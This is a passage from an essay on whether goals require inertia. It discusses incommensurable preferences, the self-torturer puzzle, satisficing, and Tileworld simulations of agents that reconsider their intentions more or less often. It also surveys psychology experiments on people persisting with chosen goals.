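Switching between unranked options can leave an agent worse off by its own ranking. Suppose a graduate wants useful work and independence, but has no rate at which she would trade one for the other. She ranks one career above another only if it is better in one respect and at least as good in the other.

| Career | Usefulness | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| A: medicine at a good hospital | 9 | 3 |
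| A-minus: medicine at a slightly worse hospital | 8 | 3 |
| B: freelance journalism | 3 | 9 |

She ranks career A above career A-minus, but she does not rank B against either. She starts with A. When B comes up, she takes it, which her ranking permits, since she does not rank A above B. Then A-minus comes up, and she takes that too, since she does not rank B above A-minus. She now has a career she ranks below the one she started with, although she never took one she ranked below the one she had at the time.

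Suppose the graduate has a colleague with the same job, ranking and offer of A-minus, but who started in journalism and never had the chance of A. The colleague can accept the offer without losing anything. A rule based only on their present options and ranking must treat them alike, so it cannot stop the graduate at the second switch without also stopping her colleague. To stop only the graduate, a rule must take into account what she gave up earlier. For example, it could forbid her to take anything she ranks below an option she has already given up.

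Such a rule makes her past relevant to what she does, but it doesn't amount to inertia. She could leave medicine for journalism on a whim, go back to the good hospital the next day if it would still hire her, and alternate for years without breaking the rule. She refuses A-minus because she could have kept A, and she need not be attached to journalism to do so.

Another rule would prevent her first switch: she keeps what she has unless she ranks the alternative higher. Every switch is then an improvement, so she can't end up below where she started. This rule can create considerable inertia, because she turns down careers that are no worse than her own. If the usefulness of journalism rose from 3 to 5 or even 8, she would still rank it neither above nor below medicine at the good hospital, so she would stay. She wouldn't leave until it reached 9, and an observer might conclude that she was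 deeply committed to medicine.

But under this rule, she would stay just as firmly in a career she had fallen into by mistake. She would also leave for any career she ranked higher, such as one with a usefulness of 9.1 and the same independence. A maximizer can therefore follow the rule, if a maximizer is any agent that never passes up an option it ranks higher than the one it has.

*Are Intentions Reasons?* (2010), which also deals with incommensurable values, argues that intending to do something is not a reason to do it. If so, the graduate's intention to be a journalist would not itself be a reason to refuse A-minus. Her disposition to stay may not need such a reason, because her ranking permits her either to stay or to leave. The traveler on the Riviera is different because she ranks Rome higher.

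### The self-torturer

Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman (2012), in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, describe a puzzle by the philosopher Warren Quinn in which a woman wears a device that gives her a constant electric shock. Each time she turns its dial up by one setting, she receives $100,000, and her pain increases by an amount she can barely feel, if at all. She can never turn the dial down. At each turn, the money seems well worth the added pain, but if she keeps going, she will end up in agony and would gladly return all the money to be back at the start.

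She prefers each setting to the one before it but prefers the first setting to the last, so her preferences are circular. No set of utilities can represent such preferences, so she is irrational under standard decision theory. Tenenbaum and Raffman find this hard to accept, since most people would take a large sum of money for a trivial increase in pain but would refuse any sum for a life of agony.

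A defender of maximizing can reply that some of the turns only seem worthwhile. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy propose letting the woman try the settings many times in different orders and describe what she feels. In Tenenbaum and Raffman's illustration, she might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 percent of the time and the next 4 percent of the time. This difference is evidence that the second setting hurts more, and she should weigh the added pain against the money. Eventually the added pain from another turn will outweigh the value of another $100,000.

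Tenenbaum and Raffman answer with the example of a smoker for whom every cigarette carries the same small chance of causing cancer. If the pleasure of one cigarette is worth the risk, so is the next. A maximizer whose preferences stay the same must therefore either always smoke or never smoke, yet it seems reasonable to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution relies on what they call vague projects, which have no definite point of completion. Someone writing a book puts down the newspaper on a Sunday afternoon and goes back to work. Reading one more article would not have prevented her from finishing the book, but always reading one more article would have. They argue that a vague project requires her to do enough work over the whole period but need not require her to work at any particular moment. It also permits her to work at a given moment even if she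 would rather do something else.

The self-torturer has two such projects: living relatively free of pain and making enough money. The first permits her to stop turning the dial, and the second requires her not to stop too early. She is rational if she stops at any setting that leaves her with acceptably little pain and enough money.

A one-time offer is different. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, who has mild back pain and is offered $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. He may accept, and they think he probably must, even if his pain is already at the level where a self-torturer would sensibly stop. The self-torturer can refuse the same offer because it belongs to a series she can't follow to the end.

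### Whether the self-torturer must keep to a plan

According to White (2017), the most common answer to the puzzle is that the self-torturer should adopt a reasonable plan about when to stop and then stick to it. She would then clearly need inertia. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that she might plan to stop at setting 25 but go on to 26 and stop there. She would have more money than she planned and pain she couldn't distinguish from the planned level, so it is hard to see what she did wrong.

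They report Bratman as replying that if she abandons her plan at 25, she can expect to slide all the way down the slope and regret it. They answer that a rational person can expect to stop before the end, because the end is plainly unacceptable. People who take a break from writing a memo to browse the web often stop in time to finish the memo, without having chosen the exact second.

They are right that one extra turn does no harm. But people also browse until it is too late, and someone who knows she does this has good reason to treat setting 25 as final. Her reason depends on a weakness she expects in herself, so it would not apply to an agent that could rely on stopping at 26. White considers both the planning solution and Tenenbaum and Raffman's solution incomplete.

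Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, defends maximizing by comparing the puzzle to the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but if you remove all but five grains from a heap of 10,000, what remains is not a heap. So removing one grain must sometimes make the difference, even if we can't say which grain does. Similarly, Elson thinks another turn of the dial is not always worth it.

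In his simplified model, each setting adds 5 units of utility in money, and the total pain at a setting is about 1.333 raised to the power of that setting. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain and the eleventh about 5.9, so the woman should stop at setting 10. By setting 16 she would be worse off than when she started. Real people's utilities are less exact, so the best stopping point is vague, but some turns still clearly make things worse. On this account, a self-torturer who stops in the right region never refuses anything clearly better.

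In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore argues that the self-torturer ought to refuse another turn at some steps, even if taking one would better satisfy her preferences at every step. If he is right, an agent should sometimes refuse what is better by its own preferences. But the self-torturer's preferences, unlike the traveler's, form a cycle.

### Goals pursued by doing enough

Tenenbaum thinks indefinite ends are the norm, and he uses them to defend satisficing. He begins with a man who buys a pair of shoes at the second store he visits. A friend tells him that Toronto has dozens more shoe stores, that he would very probably find a nicer and cheaper pair, and that he still has time to return the ones he bought. The man replies that his shoes are good enough.

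This seems rational, but Tenenbaum doubts that it is a problem for maximizers. More shopping would mean missing coffee with the friend and dealing with more sales clerks, and a maximizer can count these as drawbacks. The same may be true of someone who buys an ordinary ice cream just before a premium one arrives and keeps it, even though the store gives refunds without question. Tenenbaum agrees with the critics that if both had been in front of her from the start, she could not have justified choosing the ordinary one by saying it was good enough. So he looks for a defense of satisficing that does not depend on its producing the best results overall.

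Tenenbaum discusses cases like that of Mary, who wants to run a marathon and also likes to sing. At any moment she would rather sing for one more second than start training, and one second makes no difference to her chances in the marathon. If she always acts on this preference, she will never be ready. Yet there may be no second at which she made a mistake, or none that she could have identified. Tenenbaum calls this "top-down irrationality" because the whole pattern is irrational although no single choice in it is.

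Definite ends differ because they can leave the agent with a last chance to achieve them. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe someone who wants to buy milk on the way home and will pass seven stores that sell it. He can skip any of the first six, but if he skips all six, he must stop at the seventh. Mary never reaches a point like the seventh store, where she has to stop.

If Mary wanted to sing as much as possible and also to run the best marathon she could, these ends would conflict and she would have to revise them. Tenenbaum suggests that the smallest revision is to aim at enough singing for someone who is training and enough training for someone who sings. She succeeds if she does enough of each. There is no greatest amount of singing that leaves her able to run, or at least none she could know of, because one more moment never seems to matter. Since maximizing is impossible here, Tenenbaum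 argues, satisficing would be the right rule even for an agent with unlimited time and intelligence, although it is usually presented as a shortcut for people with limited amounts of both.

One could try to make it possible by asking Mary about gambles and constructing utilities from her answers, as with the traveler. Tenenbaum replies that her answers might not reflect a lasting disposition, or anything else that matters to whether she is rational. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) questions whether her ends are vague at all. It argues that an interest such as avoiding pain is graded, since less pain is always better than more, and that it would be strange for a writer's goal to be some vague level of quality that counts as good enough. If Mary's interest in the book is graded, she can weigh each improvement against the time it takes, and there may be a best point to stop.

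Each description fits some goals. Elson separates desires that a situation either satisfies or doesn't, such as the desire for a restful night, from desires for more or less of something, such as less pain. Mary's desire to complete a marathon is of the first kind, and her desire to run it fast is of the second. Many ordinary goals resemble completing a marathon, so Tenenbaum's argument applies to them even if some other ends are graded.

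Mary can still drop her goal under this argument, though, because the requirement to do enough applies only to ends that she holds throughout the period. Suppose she gives up the marathon on Tuesday for a triathlon that looks slightly better, and on Wednesday gives that up for a cycling race. She has not failed to do enough for any end she kept, but if she keeps switching she won't be ready for any race, because each takes months of training. A maximizer that foresees this will count the lost training against each switch, and may therefore settle on the marathon.

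Nothing in Mary's case gives her a reason to refuse the triathlon if it is clearly better even after she subtracts the lost training. The same is true of the traveler and Rome. Rome is a single offer, she ranks it above the Riviera, and she can enjoy it as soon as she arrives. Accepting would not commit her to a series that ends in agony, and she has nothing to complete by refusing. Her situation is closer to Barry's than to the self-torturer's, except that moving to Rome isn't painful.

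## Simulated agents that reconsider more or less often

The traveler knows at once that Rome is worth 11 a day and the Riviera 10. Most agents have to work out such values, and the world can change while they do. An agent might therefore do better if it did not consider some of its options. Since about 1990, computer scientists have tested this idea by building simulated agents that differ in how readily they reconsider, and comparing their scores.

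### The filter and the override

Much of this work starts from the planning agent that Bratman, Israel and Pollack designed in 1988. A filter blocks options that conflict with the agent's plans unless an override lets them through. In Cariani's description, the agent also has a library of plans it could use, and it deliberates over the options that pass the filter and forms new intentions.

The override has to take less effort than deliberation, so it will make mistakes. It will sometimes let through an option that the agent then rejects, which wastes time, and sometimes block one that the agent would have chosen. Cariani points out that an override that never made mistakes would leave nothing for deliberation to do. Bratman, Israel and Pollack did not specify what the override should look for, so later researchers had to decide that themselves.

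### Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing agents that reconsider more or less often. The agent moves one cell at a time on a square grid and has to go around obstacles. It fills holes, each made up of one or more adjoining cells, by pushing a tile onto every cell. When a hole is full, the agent earns its points, and the hole and its tiles disappear. New holes appear elsewhere while the agent is filling one, so it has to decide whether to continue with the hole it is working on.

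Their override compares points. The agent reopens deliberation when

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

Here v is the override threshold. Utilities have no natural unit, but in Tileworld the experimenter decides how many points each hole is worth, so a margin of 10 points has a definite meaning.

Deliberation takes more into account. Pollack and Ringuette considered a simple version, in which the agent picks the hole with the most points, and a more elaborate one, in which it estimates the value of each hole as

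points ÷ (distance from the agent to the hole + 2 × total distance from the hole to the tiles)

The distances to the tiles count double, presumably because the agent has to walk from the hole to each tile and then push the tile back. So the estimate is roughly the points the agent will earn per step.

Suppose v is 10 and the agent is working on hole A when either B or C appears.

| Hole | Points | Distance from agent | Distances from hole to tiles | Estimated value |
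|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 4 | 3 and 5 | 60 ÷ 20 = 3 |
| B | 80 | 10 | 5 and 10 | 80 ÷ 40 = 2 |
| C | 65 | 2 | 1 and 2 | 65 ÷ 8 ≈ 8.1 |

B offers 20 points more than A, so the override lets it through. The agent reconsiders its goal, finds that B is worth only 2 and A is worth 3, and keeps working on A. C offers only 5 points more than A, so the filter blocks it, and the agent passes up a hole worth more than twice as much as A by its own estimate. No value of v would get both cases right, because v would have to be at least 20 to block B and below 5 to let C through.

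Pollack and Ringuette also allowed v to be negative. With v at −20, the agent working on A would stop to consider a hole worth 45 points. This can be sensible, because a hole worth fewer points may be very close. With v at minus infinity, the agent considers every option. They expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, simplified Tileworld and replaced the override with a timer. Their "cautious" agent deliberates at every tick, while their "bold" agent deliberates again only after it has finished what it is doing. Other agents deliberate after a fixed number of ticks. According to Cariani, the bold agent did better when the world changed slowly, because it did not waste time reconsidering, and the cautious agent did best when the world changed very fast.

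Schut and Wooldridge, in *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, compared bold and cautious agents on a 20-by-20 grid. In their version, an agent fills a hole just by reaching it, and every hole is worth 10 points, so the agent always chooses the nearest. Each hole lasts between 240 and 960 ticks of the world's clock, and a new one appears every 60 to 240 ticks. They varied the speed of the world from 1 to 80 ticks for each step the agent takes. The shortest-lived hole therefore lasts 240 steps at the slowest speed and 3 at the fastest. They also varied how long the agent takes to make a plan, from 0 to 4 steps. They ran 25 trials of 15,000 time steps and measured each agent's score as a share of the highest possible score.

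When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent did better once the world's speed passed about 28 ticks per step. The bold agent's advantage in slow worlds is surprising, since an agent that plans instantly loses no time by reconsidering. Schut and Wooldridge say this advantage fits the intuition that an agent should stick with a plan while the world is unlikely to change much.

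Another possible explanation is that the nearest hole is not always the best one to fill first. Suppose an agent is 3 steps from a hole that will vanish after 4 more steps, and a long-lasting hole appears 2 steps away in the opposite direction. The cautious agent turns around and fills the new hole, but the old one vanishes before the agent can get back. The bold agent fills the old hole, then walks 5 steps to the new one and fills that too.

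The cautious agent always goes for what looks best at the moment, which isn't the same as maximizing points. A maximizer that knew how long the holes would last would fill the old hole first. The cautious agent is closer to Schmidtz's local optimizer, which gets the most out of each part of a task but may do worse on the whole. Its defeats in slow worlds therefore don't show that maximizers do worse than committed agents.

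The cautious agent's disadvantage is more obvious when planning takes time. If it needs 4 steps to make a plan and plans again before every move, it takes 50 steps to reach a hole 10 steps away. The bold agent plans once and gets there in 14. Schut and Wooldridge found that the cautious agent's performance fell most as planning became slower.

### Commitment in a richer world

The original Tileworld gave agents very little to deliberate about. Pollack's *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* describes a richer version in which agents must maintain their fuel supply and can stockpile tiles. Agents earn extra points for filling a hole with tiles of the right shape. They can carry several tiles at once, but this burns fuel faster.

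Pollack used this version to test the filter instead of a timer. She compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, running 51 trials for each combination, or 7,854 in all. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

More committed agents tended to score higher, although beyond a certain point further commitment made no difference. The gap between the most and the least committed agents was statistically significant at every rate of change except the slowest and the fastest. In the slowest world, scores varied widely from trial to trial because an agent sometimes had time to complete every task. In the fastest world, both agents failed at almost every task.

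Between these extremes, the advantage of commitment first grew and then shrank as the world sped up. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. A faster world produces more options to think about and leaves less time for thinking, which favors the filter. But the agent also completes a smaller share of the available tasks, so it loses more by passing up a good one.

In Pollack's experiment, the least committed agent never outperformed the most committed one, whereas Schut and Wooldridge's cautious agent outperformed the bold one when planning took no time. The time spent thinking probably explains much of the difference, since filtering saves Pollack's agents time. But the agents also had different tasks and rules for reconsidering, so the comparison is only rough.

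### Agents that decide when to think

A designer who does not know how fast the world will change can't choose in advance between a bold agent and a cautious one. Schut and Wooldridge therefore added an "adaptive" agent, which estimates as it goes whether deliberating is worthwhile. They borrowed the idea from Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who treat deliberation as an action that has benefits but takes time. Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when this would change its intentions.

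The adaptive agent can't know this beforehand, so it estimates. It divides its average distance from the cells of the grid by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. If its current hole is closer than the result, it keeps going, and otherwise it deliberates. Suppose the average distance is 10 steps and a new hole appears about every 10 steps. Twenty steps after deliberating, the agent expects two new holes to have appeared, so the cutoff is 10 divided by 2, or 5 steps. It keeps going if its hole is 4 steps away and deliberates if its hole is 8 steps away.

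When planning took no time, the adaptive agent outscored both other agents at every speed. As planning became slower, its score approached the bold agent's. When each plan took 4 steps to make, the two scored about the same, but the adaptive agent made far fewer moves. Schut and Wooldridge conclude that it still did better. That is reasonable for a robot that runs on a battery, but scores in their Tileworld don't depend on how far an agent moves.

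Commitment was measured by how much of a plan an agent carries out before planning again. The score is 0 for an agent that replans after every step and 1 for an agent that always finishes its plan. An agent that carries out 4 steps of a 10-step plan scores (4 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1), or one third. The adaptive agent became less committed as the world sped up, as one would expect, but it also became less committed as planning took longer.

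This second result is odd, because an agent that takes longer to think would seem to have reason to think less often. Schut and Wooldridge explain that more can happen while the agent is making a long plan, so it needs to replan sooner. Their shortcut may also be part of the cause. Their general theory subtracts the time that deliberation takes from its expected benefit, but their Tileworld rule has no separate term for that time.

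The two researchers later developed the approach with Simon Parsons. Cariani reports that their joint paper contains the same comparison of distances and a second design, which uses a standard mathematical model of acting over many steps without full knowledge of the situation. In a 2015 project, van Zee and Icard instead had a Tileworld agent learn a policy for when to reconsider. At each moment, the agent either follows its current plan or stops to compute a new one, and it has to learn which to do from the characteristics of its environment.

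### Vacillating and failing to notice

Persistence can also keep an agent from going back and forth between goals. *A Hybrid POMDP-BDI Agent Architecture with Online Stochastic Planning and Plan Caching* (Rens and Moodley, 2018) describes an agent whose desire for each goal grows until the agent satisfies that goal. At each update, the desire rises by 1 − s, where s measures, from 0 to 1, how far the agent's situation already satisfies the goal.

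Suppose a planetary rover's desire to take a temperature reading on a hilltop is 10, and its desire to recharge at the bottom is 9. It starts to climb. If s is 0.6 for the reading and 0.2 for recharging, each update adds 0.4 to its desire for the reading and 0.8 to its desire to recharge. After three updates, its desire for the reading is 11.2 and its desire to recharge is 11.4. A rover that always pursued its strongest desire would now turn back. As it approached the charging station, its desire for the reading might become stronger again, and it could spend all day going back and forth on the slope.

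Rens and Moodley prevent this by giving the agent's current intentions precedence over its other goals. In their example, an agent that wants to see a film and then eat a snack does not go home before eating, even though its desire to be at home grew during the film. It drops the snack only if getting one takes too long, for instance because someone has stolen its wallet. The traveler does not have this problem, because her ranking does not change as she approaches a town and she enjoys each town more than the last.

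Persistence is harmful when an agent keeps to a plan because it has missed a change. Wray and Laird (2003), in *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution*, give an example from TacAir-Soar, a system of agents that pilot aircraft in simulated combat. When the rules of engagement allow deadly force, a pilot is supposed to attack defensively if enemy planes outnumber friendly ones, and offensively otherwise. Suppose it counts four enemy planes and three friendly ones, and begins a defensive attack. One enemy then flees. The pilot should switch to an offensive attack, but if it still relies on the old count, it will keep attacking defensively. Friendly pilots may then act on the mistaken belief that it will switch.

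Such errors are hard to prevent. The pilots' knowledge covers more than 450 subtasks, sometimes nested more than ten levels deep, and a change at one level can undermine an assumption at another. A designer would have to foresee every such case. Wray and Laird prefer to build a general check into the agent's architecture, so that the agent drops assumptions that no longer fit the situation.

The Tileworld agent's override prompts it to reconsider when a rival option offers many more points, whereas the pilot should reconsider when it has lost its reason for attacking defensively. The pilot would change tactics as soon as it counted again, though until then an observer might admire its determination.

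Remembered maps can go out of date in the same way. In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) simulate an agent that has to find its way from home to food every day, although the food and the barriers may move from one day to the next. They compare strategies for using memory, from simple to sophisticated. The agent's goal is always food, so the comparison concerns how it should search rather than how readily it should change its goal.

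### Scores and goals

A designer can use experiments like these to decide how often a robot should reconsider in a given environment, but the scores don't show whether the robot has a goal. When planning takes no time, Schut and Wooldridge's bold agent scores better than the cautious agent in a slow world and worse in a fast one. Its program is the same in both worlds, and it is just as unwilling to leave a hole unfilled. If scores showed which agents had goals, moving the bold agent to the fast world would make it lose its goal because holes appeared faster there.

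The agent's rule for reconsidering is more informative, and in a simulation we can read it directly. Suppose two Tileworld agents with v at 10 are in the same cell and have the same beliefs. One already intends to fill hole A, while the other has just finished a job and has no intention yet. When hole C appears, the first agent continues towards A, while the second compares the two holes and goes to C. Adopting A therefore affects what an agent does later, as adopting a goal should. Two cautious agents in the same situation would both go to C.

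Some people will still deny that a program with a filter has goals, perhaps because they think goals require feelings or understanding. More trials would not settle that disagreement.

If comparing A with C takes time, even a maximizer may do best to use a filter, and it will then sometimes keep working on A when something better appears. But it uses the filter only to save time, so it would go to C if it could compare the holes instantly.

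## Experiments and surveys on how people hold to goals

Unlike with Tileworld agents, we have to infer people's rule for reconsidering a goal from what they do when something better comes up. In the experiments that Holton and colleagues reviewed in 2025, people's resistance to dropping their goals usually reduced their rewards.

### Keeping a first choice

Psychologists and economists often explain such persistence by sunk costs. A sunk cost is money, time or effort that someone has already spent and can't recover. It makes no difference to a maximizer, which compares only what each option will bring from now on. The medical student's past training does matter to a maximizer, because it shortens the training she still needs. The usual explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so someone who has put $500 into a failing project continues in the hope of getting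 it back, even though she wouldn't start the same project today.

Sunk costs can't explain why people keep a goal they have invested nothing in. Chu and Schulz (2022), in *Because I want to*, gave 56 adults four short stories, each about two characters in equal trouble, such as hungry kittens and lost kittens. Participants chose which to help by doing a dull task, and one choice always took more work, such as clicking 20 times instead of 5. One group saw both tasks before choosing, and on average chose the harder one in 1.14 of the four stories. The other group chose first and then learned that their choice required the harder task. They could switch, but on average they kept the harder task in 2.89 of the four stories.

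Chu and Schulz repeated the experiment by video call with 42 children aged four to six, who helped the characters by copying simple or complicated drawings. Children who saw the drawings first chose the harder drawing in an average of 1.14 stories, and children who chose a character first kept the harder drawing in an average of 2.81. Nobody in either experiment had done any work before deciding whether to switch.

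Participants might have kept the harder task because they disliked changing an answer. To test this, Chu and Schulz told 41 other adults that the characters they had chosen in two of the four stories had already received help. The adults kept the harder task in an average of 0.85 of those two stories, compared with 1.41 of the two in which the characters still needed help. Among 21 children, the averages were 1.0 and 1.5. A dislike of changing answers would have affected both kinds of story equally, so it can't be the whole explanation. It may still be part of it, since adults and children often kept the harder task even when their help was no longer needed.

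Existing preferences are harder to rule out. Neither character was meant to be more popular, but one person may care enough more about lost kittens than hungry ones to click 15 extra times for them. The harder task always goes with her favorite when she chooses first, but only about half the time when she sees everything at once. The adults who saw everything at once chose the harder task 28.5 percent of the time. If all those choices came from strong preferences, we would expect twice that, 57 percent, in the other group even if choosing a goal had no effect. The figure was 72 percent. The remaining gap favors Chu and Schulz's explanation, but chance could account for it in groups this small.

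Chu and Schulz call their study preliminary and were still collecting data from children when they published it. They also note that participants may have felt loyal to the particular animals they had promised to help.

### Progress toward a goal

Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, studied people who would lose progress if they switched goals. Thirty participants played a game in which they filled fishing nets. On each turn, they saw how much crab, octopus and fish was available and chose one to add to the net. The net could hold only one kind, so anyone who switched lost what was already in it. A full net earned 25 pence, and a partly full one earned nothing. The amounts usually changed a little from turn to turn, but sometimes one of them rose or fell sharply.

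Suppose a net has room for 40 units and contains 16 units of crab, and each turn adds 4 more, so filling it will take six more turns. If the octopus catch rises to 10 units a turn, starting again with octopus would take four. A maximizer that expected these catch rates to last would switch. If the net already contained 32 units of crab, it would stay with crab, because two more turns would fill the net.

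The researchers compared participants with a computer model that simulates many possible futures and picks the catch likely to fill the net soonest. The model fully accounts for the head start from a partly filled net. It matched people's choices better than any of the simpler rules tested, but all thirty participants stayed with their catch longer than the model would have. This bias grew as the net filled.

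The size of the bias was how much better an alternative had to be for a participant to be as likely to switch as to stay. This amount is much like the margin m that maximizers lack, except that a person near the margin sometimes switches and sometimes doesn't.

Participants might switch because their own catch collapsed, which the researchers call "frustration", or because another catch became much richer, which they call "temptation". As the net filled, both had less influence on what people did, but the influence of temptation faded more, a medium-sized difference of 0.63 standard deviations. People therefore noticed losses in their own goal more than improvements elsewhere.

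A memory test in a later session suggests why. Before each turn, symbols for the three catches flashed on the screen for half a second, and participants then clicked where each had been. They placed the symbol for their current catch more accurately than the others, even though they knew the test had no effect on the fishing. This advantage grew the longer they pursued that catch. Participants with a larger advantage also tended to persist more, with a correlation of 0.50, but with only thirty people the true correlation could plausibly be from 0.17 to 0.73.

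The researchers also tested 23 people with brain damage. The five with damage in part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, were less inclined to persist too long. They needed 0.76 fewer turns to fill a net than the other patients, and did no worse than healthy people of the same age. The sample is small, but these patients were evidently still trying to fill nets, so some of the usual persistence in this game seems unnecessary for pursuing a goal.

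The memory test also makes it less clear that people were turning down options they ranked higher. Even a maximizer can only switch to an improvement it notices. If participants took in less and less about the other catches, they may have been using something like a Tileworld filter, and might have switched if someone had pointed out how much faster octopus would fill the net.

People may also overvalue progress itself. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) had people choose repeatedly between goals that paid only on reaching a set target. Suppose the target is 30 points, and one goal is at 20 and gains 1 point a turn, while another is at 10 and gains 4. The first needs ten more turns and the second needs five. Someone who considers only the turns remaining will choose the second, while someone who considers only past progress will choose the first. People in the experiment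 did some of both, but gave past progress too much weight. This resembles the sunk-cost effect, so sunk costs may well add to people's persistence, even if they are not its only source.

### People and a model that maximizes reward

In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared people with a program that always moves to maximize its expected reward, apart from a little random error. Fifty students steered a hungry figure across a grid to either of two restaurants equally far from the start, using as few steps as possible. At each step, the figure had a 10 percent chance of drifting off course.

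In the tenth and last round, the researchers secretly made the figure drift. As soon as a student moved toward one restaurant and away from the other, the figure landed one step in the opposite direction. If it had been 6 steps from each restaurant, it would now be 7 steps from the one the student had started toward and 5 from the other. Thirty-five of the fifty students still went to the restaurant they had first moved toward, while the program did so in none of its fifty runs.

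In earlier rounds, a drift sometimes left the two restaurants equally far away by chance. Students then kept to their original destination in 30 of 41 cases, while the program did so in 26 of 52. This is weaker evidence against maximizing, because a maximizer can break ties in any way, including in favor of what it was already doing.

People also gave up options without needing to. In a second experiment, twenty students came to crossroads where two paths were equally short. One led to a single restaurant, while the other kept both restaurants within reach. After four steps, students chose the single-restaurant path about 86 percent of the time, while the program was equally likely to take either path. In an online repetition with 31 people, the figure was 64 percent after four steps, but only 34 percent when the crossroads came at the start. People preferred to keep their options open at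 first, but after a few steps they seemed to have decided, and they avoided the path that would let them change their minds.

In a third experiment, participants collected targets on a screen that always showed two targets. When they reached one, a new one appeared. They then tended to go to the target that was already there, even if the new one was just as close, as if they had planned their second move before finishing the first.

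The program can recalculate its route without effort, but people can't. Two extra steps take only a moment, so a student might lose less by carrying on than by counting squares again. A maximizer that found counting laborious might carry on too. Cheng and colleagues show that people do not behave like a reward maximizer that calculates without effort, but they do not show that people would refuse a destination they recognized as better.

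The explanation may also be social, even though the students played alone. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues propose in *Intentional commitment as a spontaneous presentation of self* that people imagine an audience even when no one is watching, and keep their commitments partly to look consistent to it. If so, a student may go on to the farther restaurant for the same reason she would keep a promise to a friend.

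### Three possible benefits

In their review, Holton and colleagues argue that persistence may be a mistake in a single task but a good policy over a lifetime. They suggest that stable goals save effort, protect choices from passing temptations and supply motivation.

A cook who has decided to make lasagne can ignore everything in the shop that doesn't go into it. She can also ask her housemate to pick up the pasta, which would waste his time if she changed her mind. If people persist with goals in order to save effort, they should persist more when they have many alternatives or when information about them is hard to get. The kitten experiment is already some evidence against this explanation, because participants could see at a glance which task was easier. A defender could reply that people bring habits from harder decisions into the laboratory, but would then need evidence that those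 habits are stronger where decisions are harder.

The argument about temptation starts from the fact that people's preferences can reverse as a reward gets close. In a simple model, the present value of a reward is its size divided by 1 plus the delay in hours. Suppose a home-cooked dinner at eight in the evening has a size of 10 and a takeaway at six has a size of 5. At nine in the morning, the dinner's present value is 10/12, or 0.83, and the takeaway's is 5/10, or 0.5. At six in the evening, the dinner's is 10/3, or 3.3, and the takeaway's is 5. Someone who reopened the question at six would buy the takeaway, although she had preferred the dinner until five. Philosophers use the term "rational non-reconsideration" for cases where she is right not to reopen the question.

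Holton and colleagues cite an experiment in which reminding people of a goal such as studying made them slower to recognize a word for a temptation, such as "basketball". They predict that people will hold to goals more firmly where they expect temptation. Equal persistence where people expected none would count against the explanation that persistence protects goals from temptation. This protection helps only if people choose their goals when they are thinking clearly, because someone who sets goals late at night after several drinks will protect her worse decisions. Holton and colleagues leave open whether people choose good moments to set goals. In the fishing game, at least, a richer catch was not a temptation people would later regret, since it would have filled the net sooner.

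The third benefit is clearest in play. A child may spend half an hour building a tower of blocks, become upset when it wobbles, and knock it down as soon as it is finished. Holton and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, in which people may start a game of football for the exercise or the company but want to win once they are playing. It is easier for a player to know what to do next when the goal is to score than when it is to be healthy. On this view, selecting a goal makes progress toward it rewarding, and people persist because they would lose that reward by stopping.

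Chu and Schulz suggest a related explanation for the kitten experiment, that a goal is valuable as soon as someone adopts it because it guides what she thinks about and does. Holton and colleagues expect people to hold more firmly to goals with abstract value, such as climbing a mountain, than to goals that satisfy a basic need, such as hunger. If people held to both equally, the case for motivation as the explanation would be weaker.

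This third benefit complicates the comparison with maximizers. Suppose that adopting the Riviera as her goal makes each day there worth 12 to the traveler instead of 10. She now ranks it above Rome, which is worth 11, so she can stay and still be a maximizer. Now suppose the Riviera is still worth 10 to her, but she will leave only for a gain of more than 2 a day. She will stay in this case too, but she is not a maximizer, because she ranks Rome higher. Researchers who record only what people choose cannot distinguish the two cases. Asking participants which option they think is better might help, because someone who requires a minimum gain before switching would sometimes name the option she had refused.

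"Rubicon" models of persistence, in which people stop considering other goals once they have chosen one, have trouble explaining why anyone gives a goal up. Holton and colleagues suggest that people instead compare progress on their current goal with a stored standard, such as the usual rate of progress. Animals seem to do something similar when they leave a patch where food is running out. This rule resembles a satisficer's, which is to stay put while things are good enough. It would explain why a collapse in their current catch influenced people more than an equal improvement in another catch.

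Holton and colleagues also cite an analysis of many studies in which people who could let go of goals generally reported less stress. But among people at risk of depression, letting go was associated with more depressive symptoms, possibly because depression makes people give up too easily.

### Inertia and the meaning of "goal"

These experiments are good evidence that human goals usually have inertia, but they can't show that a goal must have it. The researchers count something as a participant's goal once she has selected it, and then measure how firmly she keeps it. In the first kitten experiment, three of the 27 adults who chose before seeing the tasks switched to the easier one in every story. As Chu and Schulz use the word, these three had goals and abandoned them. Someone who thinks goals require persistence could say they had only expressed a preference. Testing more people would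 show how common such switching is, but not which description of it is right.

The instructions in the restaurant experiment were to reach either restaurant quickly, so each restaurant was arguably just a means to that goal. The 15 students who went to the nearer one in the last round kept the goal and changed their route, like the woman who gladly switched to a better film. The other 35 were attached to a means that now served their goal less well. This is a better fit for Bratman's claim that intentions resist reconsideration than for any claim about final goals.

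### What the Maximization Scale measures

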